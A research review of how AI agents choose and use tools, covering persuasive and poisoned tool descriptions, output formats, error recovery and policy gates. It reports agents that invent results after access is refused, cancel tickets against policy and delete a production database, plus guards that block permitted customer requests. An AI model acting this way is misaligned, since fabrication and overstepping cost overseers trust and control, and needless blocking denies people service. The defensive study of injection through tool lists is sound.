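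The best predictor of a service's share was how closely its description matched the meaning of the request. Promotional wording had little consistent influence, which seems to contradict Wang and Faghih. But those two studies changed the wording and held the function constant, while Blankenstein and colleagues looked for correlations among 50 existing services that differ in many ways at once. A correlation across so few services could easily miss an effect that an experiment would find. The results do suggest that promotional wording explains little of how agents choose among current services. The features the team measured left most of the variation unexplained.

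Some of the remaining preference may come from training. When the team further trained a small model on text full of references to one language-identification service, that service's share rose from 0.6% to 12.8%. Editing tool definitions would not reveal such a preference.

The argument schema influences the choice too. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) changed one part of a definition at a time and tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In a choice between two email tools, renaming one tool's `to` argument as `recipient_id` cut that tool's share to between 1% and 10%, compared with 35% to 51% when the argument was renamed `receiver`. The models probably avoided the tool because `recipient_id` suggests an account number and the user had supplied an email address. That is a sensible inference from the schema,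 but the tool would have worked. The drop disappeared when both tools had the same explanation of the field.

When the tools were otherwise equivalent, models often chose by position in the list. Given two order-placing tools that differed only in name, all five models chose the first in at least 92% of trials. The preferred position can change, though. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always chose the first of these tools, but it chose the second in 79% of Wang's trials with two neutral descriptions. A developer therefore can't correct for position with a fixed order and has to shuffle the list.

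A requirement in the user's request can override these habits. When the request asked for a copy to a second person and only one email tool had a `cc` field, all five models chose that tool every time, even when it was listed second. When Li and colleagues also renamed the tool's recipient field `recipient_id`, three of the models chose the tool in only 53% to 67% of trials, although it was still the only one that could fulfil the request.

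One biased choice can also lead to others. *Tool Selection Bias Amplifies in Multi-turn User–Agent Interactions* found that agents tend to reuse a tool they chose earlier in a conversation, even after unrelated exchanges. They sometimes do this when it is the wrong tool for the new request.

### Why a description can steer an agent

A good tool description explains what the tool does and instructs the model when to use it. The refund description in the previous section includes instructions to look up the order first and not to use the tool for goodwill credit, which the shop wants the agent to follow. A model that follows such instructions will tend to follow "should be called whenever possible" as well, because both are plain text in the same field.

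Nothing makes a tool's specification match its behaviour, which Faghih and colleagues consider the core limitation of current tool calling. The developer of a weather tool can describe it as accurate and actively maintained without changing its code.

Wang models providers' incentive to praise their own tools as a prisoner's dilemma. Each provider gains by adding praise whatever the others do, but once everyone has added it, their shares of traffic return to where they began. Given the measured effects, a provider in a two-tool registry benefits from adding praise unless the effort outweighs the value of 82% to 92% of the traffic it would get from an even split, and writing four sentences takes far less effort than that.

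The same openness creates a more serious risk, because a third party's description can contain instructions unrelated to its tool, such as how the agent should handle the user's files. The agent reads them as soon as the harness loads the definition, even if it never calls the tool. Li and colleagues cite several studies of such poisoned or manipulated definitions. This is prompt injection through the tool list, so a filter that inspects only tool outputs will miss it.

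### Taking the persuasion out

Warning the agent is the easiest defence, but it does little. In Wang's exploratory study, a line in the system prompt saying that some tools came from commercial partners changed the choices of only one of the five models. A "Sponsored" label on the promoted tool worked better, lowering its share of selections by 26 to 34 percentage points in four of the five models, but most of them still chose it more than half the time. Labelling also requires someone to know which descriptions to label.

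Wang got better results by presenting limits, such as a maximum number of recipients, as separate fields and removing the sales text. On tasks with a numerical limit, nano then chose the capable tool 88% of the time, up from 49%, and mini chose it 100% of the time, up from 89%. The format accounted for about two thirds of nano's gain, while mini benefited only from the removal of the sales text. A registry (a public directory of tools) could require this format for all its entries, but someone would still have to check that the fields are true, a step Wang did not test.

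Blankenstein and colleagues took the final choice of tool away from the agent's model. A smaller model first picks out every tool that can do the job, and ordinary code then chooses among them at random. In their test, 99.6% of the tools the smaller model kept were suitable, and it kept 89% of the suitable ones. Praise in a tool's description can't influence the random choice, though it might still help an unsuitable tool through the first stage. However, the method treats all suitable tools as equally good, so a slow or careless provider gets as many calls as a reliable one.

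### What if the tool changes and its description does not?

All of these measures deal with what the agent reads. A harder case is a tool whose behaviour changes while its description stays the same. Suppose the shop's support agent uses an outside company's `send_email` tool, described as "Send an email to a customer." It works as described for six months. Then the company alters its server to also keep a copy of every message, without changing the tool's name, description or schema.

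A trusted registry can verify who runs the server and examine the tool before listing it. These checks keep out impostors and obvious fakes, but the email tool worked as described when the registry examined it. The registry helps here only if it keeps testing the tools it lists or removes them quickly after a complaint. Review by the shop has the same weakness. An employee who reads every definition before the agent sees it can delete the assertive line or an instruction about the user's files, but would find nothing suspicious in "Send an email to a customer."

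Signed definitions protect the text on its way to the agent. The publisher uses a private key to compute a signature over the name, description, schema and version number, and the harness checks it with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone has altered even one character since. A valid signature confirms who published the definition, but not that the definition is true. The email company's signature remains valid after the change because the signed text is the same. Signing protects more when the tool runs on the shop's own machines, because the signature can then cover the code as well and the shop can stay on a version it has examined. The code may still pass the message to an outside service that the signature doesn't cover.

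Alerts work similarly. The harness stores a fingerprint of each definition when someone approves it, compares it with the current one whenever it fetches the list, and asks for approval again if they differ. This can catch new instructions added to a description after it passed review. The email tool would not trigger an alert, though. Frequent alerts about corrected typos might also teach staff to approve changes without reading them.

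As a direction for future work, Faghih and colleagues suggest choosing tools by their past performance, either for the same user or for a wider community. This is the only defence here based directly on how tools behave. If a weather tool starts returning wrong forecasts, its record gets worse regardless of its description, and agents can switch to another. But the record would get worse only after some users had received bad results. New tools would have no record, and a biased agent gives most of its calls to the tools it already prefers, so the others would never build one up. A community's records would also need protection against providers who submit favourable reports about themselves.

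Even a perfect record of results would miss the extra copy of the shop's emails, because every message still reached its customer and the tool still returned "sent". If the tool runs on the shop's machines, network rules that allow it to contact only the mail server could block the extra copy. If it runs on the company's server, the shop can't see or control what happens to a message once it arrives there. The shop can only limit what the agent puts in the message, for example by keeping payment details out.

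## How does the form of a tool's output affect the agent's next step?

A tool that does exactly what its description promises can still lead an agent into a bad call, because the model reads the tool's output before deciding what to do next. Suppose `issue_refund` returns only "OK". If the customer writes an hour later that no money has arrived, the agent can't tell whether the payment covered the full €40, whether it is still on its way, or whether a second call would pay the customer twice. A more useful output might be:

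```json
{
  "status": "completed",
  "amount_refunded": 40.00,
  "remaining_refundable": 85.00,
  "currency": "EUR",
  "safe_to_retry": false
}
```

The agent can now see that repeating the call would be unsafe and that €85 of the order remains, so a later request for €100 must be a mistake. It no longer has to guess these things, though it may still ignore the fields.

### Declaring what a tool returns

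Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a tool definition can include an output schema, which specifies the fields of the result and their types. The server must return matching data in a field called `structuredContent`, and the MCP specification recommends that clients check the data against the schema. If a faulty update made a payment tool omit `amount_refunded`, the client could report an error instead of passing an incomplete result to the model. For older clients, the server should also return the same JSON as ordinary text.

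An output schema can take very little work to add. The official Python kit derives it from the function's declared return type, as Model Context Protocol's *Structured Output* explains. But servers don't always follow their own schemas. In a forum post, *Xcode 26.3 MCP server output missing `structredContent`*, a developer reports that the server in Apple's programming tool Xcode declares an output schema for its list of windows but returns no structured content.

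Schemas can also help the model itself interpret a tool's output. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (Kate, Rizk and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 1,298 questions about real JSON results from services such as hotel and flight-seat searches. Adding the schema to the prompt improved accuracy for all 15 models when they wrote code to extract the answer, but for only seven when they answered directly from the data.

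### How much should a tool return?

In the same study, longer results generally led to worse answers. As the JSON grew from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens, accuracy fell by 7% for GPT-4o and 91% for Mistral Large. Models also did better when the relevant record was near the end. A typical error was picking the right field from the wrong record, such as the floor area of a different hotel room. A support agent that made this error could read the total of a neighbouring order and refund too much.

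Kate and colleagues then cut each result down to the parts needed for the answer, about a twelfth of its original length on average. Accuracy rose by 8 to 38 points, depending on the model. These gains are an upper limit, because the team used the code that computed the correct answer to decide what to keep, and developers of real tools can't know in advance which fields a question will need. The cuts both shortened and simplified the results, so the test can't separate the two effects. The team found no clear link between accuracy and nesting depth, which is often suspected of causing errors. The models tested are now old, and current ones probably handle long results better.

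Whether a concise or verbose format leads to more accurate answers can depend on the question. *AgentLongBench* (2026) compared the two in histories of 128,000 tokens. On questions about tool responses, accuracy was 36.0% with the concise format and 25.3% with the verbose one. On questions about the environment's responses, it was 47.3% with the concise format and 68.2% with the verbose one. The likely reason is how much text a model had to cover to gather the evidence. The verbose format increased that amount from about 3,000 to 11,400 tokens for tool responses, but reduced it from about 2,000 to 540 for environment responses.

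Anthropic recommends letting the agent choose how much detail a tool returns, using an argument called `response_format` that can be set to "concise" or "detailed". In Anthropic's example, a concise result from Slack takes 72 tokens and contains only the text of a thread, while the detailed version takes 206 tokens and adds the identifiers that the agent needs to fetch the replies. For results that could be very long, Anthropic suggests filters, pagination (returning one page at a time) or truncation. Claude Code limits tool responses to 25,000 tokens by default.

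Truncating a tool's output is risky if nothing in it shows that entries are missing. A list of a customer's refunds that stops after 50 entries looks complete, so if the refund for a lamp is further down, the agent may conclude that the shop never issued it. A closing line such as "50 of 83 refunds shown; search by order number for the rest" would make this mistake less likely.

Anthropic also advises replacing cryptic identifiers with readable names, and reports that this made Claude more precise in retrieval tasks. But two customers can share a name, so a refund tool needs a unique identifier to tell them apart. The MCP specification favours opaque identifiers for things like shopping baskets, because agents may try to parse or guess identifiers with a visible structure. A tool can follow both recommendations by returning a name for the model to read and an identifier for it to use in its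 next call.

There is little evidence for these design rules. Anthropic has published no figures for the separate effects of readable names, response modes or pagination, and *AgentLongBench* tests how well agents read rather than how they choose the next call.

### Does it matter whether the result is JSON?

The notation of a tool's output seems to matter less than its length, at least on average. *Notation Matters* (Kutschka and Geiger, 2026) describes an experiment by McMillan in which 11 models wrote database queries from information in JSON, YAML, Markdown or a compact notation called TOON. Across 9,649 trials, the format had no significant effect on overall accuracy, although individual models varied by a few points. Similarly, *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) found that the accuracy of its fully trained agents stayed within about 1% of the original after simple changes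 to the format of tool outputs.

Compact notations are a harder test because they are less common in models' training data. TOON replaces most of JSON's brackets and quotation marks with indentation and table rows, while TRON defines a repeated structure once and then lists only the values. Kutschka and Geiger used each in place of JSON for tool definitions and results, testing five configurations of open-weight models on four benchmarks. Averaged over the benchmarks, TOON reduced token use by 2% to 18% and lowered accuracy by up to 9 points. TRON reduced token use by up to 27%, with changes in accuracy ranging from a gain of 3 points to a loss of 14. With TOON, Mistral Small's accuracy fell from 89% to 53% on part of one benchmark but rose 13 points on another. The study changed the format of tool definitions and results together, so the effect of changing the results alone is unknown.

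*HYVE* (2026) describes a system for feeding machine data to models. It reports token savings of up to 31% with the TOON format, but the system uses indented JSON by default because TOON can make the model's own structured output worse. Good comparisons of JSON with plain sentences as tool output are hard to find. According to Anthropic, no single format suits every task and agent.

### When a call fails

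MCP separates protocol errors, such as a call to an unknown tool, from errors in carrying out a valid request. The server marks an execution error with `isError` and should include feedback the model can act on. The specification gives the example "Invalid departure date: must be in the future", followed by the current date. If the refund tool returned only "Error 422", the agent would have to guess what was wrong with its request. It could correct the request more easily after reading "400.00 EUR exceeds the 85.00 EUR still refundable on order A-1042", but it could also respond by requesting €85 when the customer is owed €40.

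*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested how open models react to three kinds of tool error. The right response was to repeat the call after a temporary failure, correct it after a fixable error, and stop and tell the user after a refusal of access. When the tool's output contained only the error, five of the first six models repeated the call after a temporary failure in at most 37% of cases. Adding one sentence about what to do next led five of the six to make better choices after temporary and fixable errors.

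The position of the error also affected what models did next. When the harness deleted the failed call and described it in an earlier user message, most models recovered more often. But when Llama 3.3 70B could not fix the error, it stopped calling tools in only 2% of cases, compared with 95% when the harness changed nothing. When the harness kept the failed call and put the same description in a new message, the model stopped every time.

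In a small trial, a data service refused access to a coding agent. Without added guidance, the agent reported the problem in seven of 12 runs and wrote a file of invented results in the other five. With guidance, it reported the problem in all 12 runs and invented nothing.

A harness that adds such guidance has to work out what kind of failure occurred. On ToolMaze, a benchmark of tool failures, Woo and colleagues' rules gave correct guidance for only 29.8% of explicit errors, but still raised success on those errors by 14.2 points for small models and 10.5 for larger ones. A client that knew the exact kind of each fault scored a further 17 to 19 points higher, so a tool's author, who knows how the tool can fail, should state the kind of fault in the error. In an audit that Woo and colleagues cite, MCP servers used typed fields to flag 18 of 21 deliberately caused failures, but never to give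 a cause or a remedy.

Tool output that advises the agent to retry is dangerous when the tool moves money. If a refund call times out, the payment may already have gone through. Woo and colleagues therefore recommend such advice only for calls that read data, calls that are safe to repeat, and systems that filter out duplicates. Their experiments did not measure side effects. After a timeout, the refund tool should return the status "unknown" and direct the agent to look up the order's refunds before trying again.

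### When nothing signals a failure

Agents are much worse at spotting a wrong result that looks normal than an explicit error. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran six models on 24 multi-step tasks and introduced one fault into most runs. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of cases when the tool returned an error, and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible but wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20% to 60%. They also reported problems in 26.8% of cases where the call had succeeded, so some apparent detections may be false alarms.

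When Kraishan instructed two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check the result of every call, their detection rate for wrong values didn't improve, going from 60.6% to 59.6%. Reasoning models detected faults less often than their standard counterparts, by 9.3 percentage points. These figures count only problems that the agents mentioned in writing, so they may leave out some that the agents noticed but didn't mention.

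The wrong values had little effect on the final state of the simulated environments. Kraishan points out that a value an agent only reads may change what it reports to the user without changing what it does. Wrong values are a greater risk for the shop, because the agent may use an order total from one call as the amount in the next.

A result can also mislead by omission. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of the scientific tool collection ToolUniverse, warns that missing qualifiers, such as the scope of a search, can change how an agent interprets a result without causing an error. If a refund lookup covers only the past 30 days but returns just "no refunds found", the agent could repeat a refund that was issued earlier.

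Ordinary code can catch some of these failures. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) describes a detector that checks results against known rules, such as that a refund can't exceed the order total. When a result breaks a rule, the detector adds a notice of the problem and a list of tools that might help, and the agent decides what to do. According to Woo and colleagues, this raised success on ToolMaze from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. A version that used only schemas achieved much of the gain but raised more alarms. The method is less reliable for faults that its rules don't cover.

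### Letting code read the results

In programmatic tool calling, the model writes a short program that calls the tools and processes their results. The program runs in a sandbox and pauses at each tool call until the result arrives. Anthropic gives the example of finding which members of a 20-person team exceeded their travel budget. With ordinary calls, more than 2,000 expense items enter the model's context, and the model has to add them up. The program instead fetches the expenses and budgets, does the sums and prints the names of those over the limit, so the model reads only those names.

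Anthropic reports that programmatic tool calling cut average token use on complex research tasks from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy on an internal retrieval test rose from 25.6% to 28.5%. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) compared programmatic with direct calls on 174 tasks in a simulated software company (TheAgentCompany) and 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law (APEX-Agents).

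| Benchmark and model | Score, direct → programmatic | Tokens per task, direct → programmatic |
|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | 44.9% → 52.9% | 945,000 → 406,000 |
| TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | 45.3% → 45.1% | 465,000 → 242,000 |
| APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | 41.1% → 40.1% | 397,000 → 337,000 |
| APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 | 39.8% → 37.8% | 328,000 → 256,000 |

The token savings are consistent, but the score improved in only one of the four comparisons. Both models scored even higher on TheAgentCompany with a plain command line, at 69.4% and 67.1%. But a command line lets the agent run arbitrary code, so Mak and colleagues recommend it only where the developer can isolate that code. They recommend programmatic calling where policy requires a fixed list of tools.

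Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, found that 11 of 14 models were at least as accurate when they wrote tool calls as code as when they used ordinary JSON. Average accuracy was lower with code, at 77.0% against 78.6%, because three OpenAI models often wrote programs with broken line breaks. But the test functions only returned their own arguments, so the study tested how well models write calls, not how well they handle results.

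Kate and colleagues found that when GPT-4o switched from answering directly to writing code, 40% of its answers to questions that required combining records went from wrong to right, and 2% went from right to wrong. For simple lookups, 14% went from right to wrong and 1% from wrong to right. An agent should therefore read a single order directly but use code to total a year of refunds. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (2026) offers a ready-made component for the second case that has the model write a function to extract the answer from a long JSON result.

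Code can also go wrong without the model noticing. One of the services that Kate and colleagues used returned prices as text beginning with "USD", which a program expecting numbers would mishandle. Anthropic therefore advises developers to document return formats in the tool description.

Programs can also fail partway through. On TheAgentCompany, Mak and colleagues found that 65.2% of programmatic calls reported success, compared with 93.3% of direct calls. If a program stops after issuing three of five refunds, running it again could issue those three refunds a second time. In Anthropic's version, developers choose which tools a program may call, so the shop can allow order lookups and leave out `issue_refund`. Each call from a program also reaches the developer's software as a separate request, so a gate can still check it.

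### Valid structure, hostile content

Suppose the order lookup has an output schema with a numeric `total`, a `status` limited to three values, and a free-text `delivery_note`. A planted instruction to refund €400 would fail validation in the first two fields but pass in the third. Strict types therefore reduce the number of fields that can carry an injection, but any field containing text written by a stranger still can. Programmatic calling keeps the note out of the model's context only if the program doesn't print it.

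Kutschka and Geiger cite work by Alshaer showing that the TOON notation's lack of explicit delimiters lets an attacker's text pass for separate fields of a tool's result. JSON marks where each text value begins and ends, but the model may still follow an instruction inside it.

The MCP specification requires servers to sanitise their outputs, but this offers little protection if the server is hostile or faulty. A schema check would accept an `amount_refunded` of 40 even if the payment code had sent €400, and the shop would find the error only by comparing the result with its bank records.

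## Does an agent keep to a rule that is only written in its instructions?

A schema can require a refund amount to be a number, but it can't express that the customer must confirm first or that the item must have arrived damaged. Developers usually put such rules in the system prompt, the instructions that the model reads at the start of every conversation. The best-known test of whether agents follow them is τ-bench (tau-bench), which Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, released in June 2024.

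### How τ-bench works

The agent handles customer support for an airline or an online shop. Its system prompt contains the company's policy, a second model plays the customer, and the agent's tools read and change a simulated database. Under the airline's policy, customers can cancel within 24 hours of booking, or if the airline has cancelled the flight. Otherwise, economy passengers can cancel only if they bought travel insurance. The agent must also get the customer's explicit confirmation before it cancels anything.

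OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench*, a leaderboard from a company that routes requests to many models, describes a task in which a customer wants to cancel an uninsured basic economy ticket bought more than 24 hours earlier. GPT-4o-mini refused in one run, but in another it looked up the booking, cancelled it anyway and promised a $208 refund.

After each conversation, a program runs the correct tool calls on a fresh copy of the database and compares the result with the database the agent left. It may also check that the agent told the customer certain facts, such as a total price, and it gives no partial credit.

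Because the same agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time, the benchmark also measures consistency. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, its score for k attempts is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

This is the share of all possible groups of k attempts in which every attempt succeeded, averaged over the benchmark's tasks. An agent that succeeds in three of four attempts at a task scores 0.75 for k = 1 but 0 for k = 4.

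### Scores then and now

Early agents did badly at keeping to rules that were only written in their instructions. In *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025) looked at the 22 airline tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids. With the policy in its prompt, the agent succeeded in 45.0% of attempts, and its pass^10 score was 22.7%.

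Scores have since risen a lot. In OpenRouter's snapshot of early December 2026, GPT-5.1 had the highest score, 80.0%, on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the second version. Sierra reports in *𝜏-knowledge* that frontier models routinely score above 80% on the airline, retail and telecom tasks. *Benchmark Health Index*, an assessment of benchmarks published in February 2026, found the telecom tasks much closer to saturation than the airline tasks.

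Sierra made the third version harder by adding a bank whose policies are spread over 698 documents. The agent has to find the relevant ones itself, and an average task draws on 18.6 of them. When Sierra released these tasks in March 2026, the best model, GPT-5.2, passed 25.5% of them. Giving the agent the right documents raised the best score only to about 40%. GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4%. In Artificial Analysis' own runs, published as *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark*, Qwen3.8 Max leads with 51.3%.

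These scores don't measure how often agents break rules. An agent can also fail by adding up fares wrongly, and Zwerdling and colleagues report that the original τ-bench team attributed only a quarter of failures to misunderstood rules or domain knowledge. Some tasks were also faulty. Princeton HAL reports in *τ-bench (airline, original)* that 24 of the original 50 airline tasks have known problems, such as wrong answer keys, and Sierra corrected many tasks for the third version, as it explains in *𝜏³-Bench*. Other tasks are too easy to pass, because when the right outcome is a refusal, an agent that does nothing leaves the database in the correct state.

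### Does it help to put the rule somewhere else?

A developer could move a rule from the system prompt into the description of the tool it concerns. A short search found no experiment that compares how often agents misuse a tool when the same warning is in its description and when it is in the system prompt.

*Mind the GAP* (2026) tested three versions of a system prompt that differed only in their endings. One told the agent to verify that each action was authorised before calling a tool, another urged it to call tools proactively, and the third had no extra text. It would be easy to also test the verification instruction in the tool descriptions and compare the results with those from the system prompt.

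The closest evidence comes from *SCOPE* (2025), which gave agents general guidelines for their work in either the system prompt or the user's message. Agents made 1,714 errors without the guidelines, 1,461 with them in the system prompt and 1,000 with them in the user's message, though their answers were most accurate when the guidelines were in the system prompt. So placement can change behaviour, but these guidelines were meant to make agents effective rather than to keep them within their authority.

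Repeating the rules just before they apply helped at most slightly when Zwerdling and colleagues tested it. They showed the agent the whole policy again before every action and asked it to reconsider. In a second version, they showed it only a compact list of the rules for each tool. The pass^10 score was 22.7% without reminders and no higher than 27.3% with either version.

*Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) found that rewriting a policy in a different style changed how often coding agents complied with it. The paper also cites a test of open-source projects' contribution rules, in which four models never complied with rules that required rejecting a contribution, even when the prompt included the exact rule.

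### Which rules should code enforce?

Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls asking a model to obey a rule "Pretty Please" enforcement, because an instruction may guide the model but can't guarantee the result. A model may err at random, cut corners to finish its task, or follow an attacker's text instead. Baracaldo cites an attack on agents' stored memory that defeated access rules written in the prompts of four agents and also got past three guards built on language models.

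The paper sorts rules by how precisely they can be stated, and enforcement methods by how reliable they are. A list of forbidden words is precise, so ordinary code can enforce it every time. "Prevent hateful speech" is vague, and a trained classifier that is sometimes wrong may be the best available way to enforce it. Baracaldo considers it a mistake to rely on a model to follow a precise rule when code could enforce it. The paper's main example is a coding agent that deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. An access control could have prevented the deletion.

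Baracaldo doesn't object to putting the rule in the prompt as well, since it helps the agent plan. For the shop, code should check that a refund doesn't exceed the order total, while a model or an employee has to judge whether a photo shows a broken lamp.

The argument is sound, but it assumes that someone can turn the written rule into correct code. Company policies run to many pages of ordinary prose, and much has gone wrong in attempts to translate them automatically.

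### Turning a policy into guards

Zwerdling and colleagues developed a two-stage method. Before deployment, a model reads the policy and the tool definitions and identifies which sentences apply to which tool. The three airline rules above, for instance, all apply to `cancel_reservation`. The model also writes examples of requests that comply with each rule and requests that break it. A second model turns these examples into software tests, then writes a guard for each tool and revises it until the guard passes the tests or the model runs out of attempts.

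Once the agent is running, the harness calls the guard before it calls the tool. The guard can read the arguments, the conversation and the database. If the tool call would break a rule, the guard blocks it and returns an explanation so the agent can change its plan.

On the 22 tasks with forbidden requests, the guards raised success from 45.0% to 68.5%, and pass^10 from 22.7% to 50.0%. But the two models that did best overall at the first stage, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini, found only 77% and 83% of the policy passages relevant to each tool, and the complete pipeline's guards passed only 75% of 61 tests the team wrote by hand. Adding irrelevant rules to the policy made the first stage less accurate, so it may also do worse on company policies that are longer than the benchmark's.

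When every customer in a test asks for something forbidden, the test also can't show whether a guard blocks too much. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, ran the released guards on all 50 airline tasks with GPT 5.4 as the agent. The guards raised success from 86.5% to 96.9% on tasks that called for a refusal, but lowered it from 43.3% to 21.2% on tasks with a permitted change. Kang and colleagues were testing a competing method, but their result fits what Zwerdling and colleagues saw in their own tests, where some guards failed on legitimate requests because they contained invented code that stopped them from finishing.

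### The rule that locked every door

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) studied these translation errors in *NOMOS*. Their system uses rules that consist of a condition, the tools the rule applies to and the policy sentence it came from, and doesn't let a model write free-form code. A rule can block a tool until its condition is true (the customer has confirmed) or while it is true (the ticket is basic economy). A person lists the possible conditions in advance and records which arguments each one needs and which tools can make it true.

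A program first splits the policy into clauses. A model then matches each clause to conditions and tools five times. Ordinary code checks whether each resulting rule can work, using only the tool schemas and the prepared lists. The system then keeps only the rules that win a majority vote.

The most instructive failure came from a sentence that any employee would understand. The shop's policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer before doing anything else. The model turned this into a rule that blocked all tools until the customer was authenticated, including the two that look up a customer's identity. Since those were the only tools that could authenticate anyone, no conversation could ever get past the first step. The repair removes from a rule any tool that can satisfy its condition:

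```text
Extracted: until the customer is authenticated, block every tool.

Repaired:  until the customer is authenticated, block every tool
           except find_user_id_by_email and find_user_id_by_name_zip.
```

An employee assumes this exception without noticing, but a gate enforces the sentence as written. The check covers only one rule at a time, so two rules can still block each other's tools.

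Another faulty rule required the customer's confirmation before the agent used any of eight airline tools that only look things up or do calculations. A further rule required authentication at the airline, which has no tool for it. Of the candidate rules, 29 of the 79 for the airline and 7 of the 53 for retail had structural faults. When Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks in a separate test, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work. A much larger model also produced faulty rules, including one that would have blocked all 14 airline tools.

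A rule can also run correctly but misstate the policy. A telecom policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the model produced a rule that blocked payment requests for overdue bills. The rule passed every structural check. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying old conversations, in which the rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests made in successful runs.

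### What the finished gate achieved

The final rule sets had ten rules for the airline and five for the shop. The gate takes its facts only from tool results and the customer's own messages, so the agent can't satisfy a rule by asserting that the customer agreed. Yu and colleagues used separate, hand-written rules to count violations, and they counted only calls that change data. The agent was gemma-4-26B, a small open-weight model.

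| Measure | Airline, no gate → gate | Retail, no gate → gate |
|---|---|---|
| Data-changing calls that broke a rule | 66.3% → 2.6% | 30.8% → 6.9% |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% → 47.6% | 52.4% → 50.2% |
| Tasks completed without a violation | 32.4% → 47.6% | 41.0% → 47.8% |

The changes in the middle row are not statistically significant, although the airline's gain was significant when the agent had to succeed two, three or four times. The last row shows why τ-bench scores can overstate an agent's performance. Without the gate, 52 of the 239 successful retail runs contained a violation that the benchmark's own check missed.

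Most of the blocked calls lacked the customer's confirmation, but the confirmation rule can be read in two ways. If the agent announces three changes and the customer replies "yes", that reply may or may not cover all three. Yu and colleagues required a separate confirmation for each change, which gives the airline agent a violation rate of 66.3% without a gate. If one "yes" covers all the announced changes, the rate is 36.8%, and the gate still cuts it to 2.6%. Someone has to decide which reading the company intended. Similarly, the system turned "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" into a rule that also blocked cabin upgrades, which the airline allows. The team's hand-written rules contained the same mistake.

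The gate stopped most violations it had a rule for. Of the 40 violations that remained in retail, 21 fell under two clauses the system had never turned into rules.

Part of the airline's improvement may also come from how easy it is to pass by doing nothing. With the gate on, the gemma agent changed data 116 times instead of 353. When Yu and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B with the same rules, it made only 28 changes in 250 runs, yet its success rate rose from 22.8% to 46.8%. At least 89 of the 117 successful runs therefore involved no change. Preventing a wrong cancellation is useful, but this result is little evidence of whether the agent could still serve customers who were entitled to a change.

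The gate's harm to ordinary tasks was much clearer on the prompt injection benchmark AgentDojo. AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote a one-page policy for each environment. With the gemma agent, the gate cut the attack success rate from 46.5% to zero in banking and from 70.5% to zero on Slack. But the share of ordinary Slack tasks completed fell from 90.5% to 14.3%. The rules mostly blocked actions on people, channels or links that the user hadn't named, and many legitimate tasks require the agent to act on something it has just read. In banking, the completion rate fell by 8.3 percentage points. One blocked task was a request to pay a bill whose account number appeared only in the bill.

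### Steering the whole conversation

A gate acts only when the agent proposes a call, which is too late to enforce some rules. In τ²-bench's telecom tasks, the agent has to diagnose a fault, talk the customer through a fix on their own phone, and then check that it worked. An agent that skips the diagnosis breaks the procedure without making a forbidden call.

Kang and colleagues' system, PolicyGuide, turns the policy into a graph of steps instead of a list of prohibitions. Each time the customer writes, a second model reads the conversation, finds the first step the agent hasn't completed and inserts a message telling the agent to do it. Evidence of eligibility must come from tool results, but the customer's word is enough for choices and consent. If the agent tries to change data too early, the harness removes the call and sends a correction.

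Kang and colleagues compared PolicyGuide with the code guards and with PolicyGuard, an earlier system of theirs in which a model reviews each data-changing call. These are the airline results for single attempts with GPT 5.4:

| Guardrail | Tasks requiring refusal | Tasks with a permitted change | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 43.3% | 64.0% |
| Code guards (Zwerdling) | 96.9% | 21.2% | 57.5% |
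| PolicyGuard | 100.0% | 44.2% | 71.0% |
| PolicyGuide | 97.9% | 58.7% | 77.5% |

PolicyGuide was the only one that clearly helped with permitted changes. Its largest gain was in telecom, where the share of tasks the agent completed in all four attempts rose from 19.3% to 61.4%. In retail the gain was under two points and not significant. But the telecom baseline is suspiciously low. Without guidance, GPT 5.4 completed 38.4% of telecom tasks at the first attempt, far below the 80% that Sierra calls routine for frontier models. OpenRouter points out that the choice of model for the simulated customer can shift scores. A weak set-up may have left more room for improvement.

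In another test, Kang and colleagues removed the second model and put the finished graph in the agent's own prompt. On tasks with a permitted change, the agent did no better than with the plain policy in any of the three domains, and it did much worse in retail. The benefit therefore came from having something outside the agent keep track of the next step, since a clearer statement of the procedure was not enough.

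But PolicyGuide doesn't offer the certainty that Baracaldo asks for. A model judges whether each step is complete, and it can be wrong. After the harness removes one premature call, it lets further calls through until the customer writes again, so an agent that repeats the call will succeed. The second model also costs about $0.40 per conversation, whereas the NOMOS gate runs in microseconds without calling a model. The two could work together, with PolicyGuide guiding the agent through the procedure and a strict gate blocking the few calls that must never happen early.

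### Do newer models still need gates?

There is good evidence that better models follow rules without guardrails, which is the most obvious objection to adding them. In tests by Kang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 without a guardrail handled 23 of the 24 airline refusal tasks correctly in all four attempts, compared with 18 for GPT 5.4. PolicyGuide could therefore improve Claude's result by only one task. The violation rates of 66% and 87% in the NOMOS study come from much weaker models, so they provide little evidence of how a frontier model would behave.

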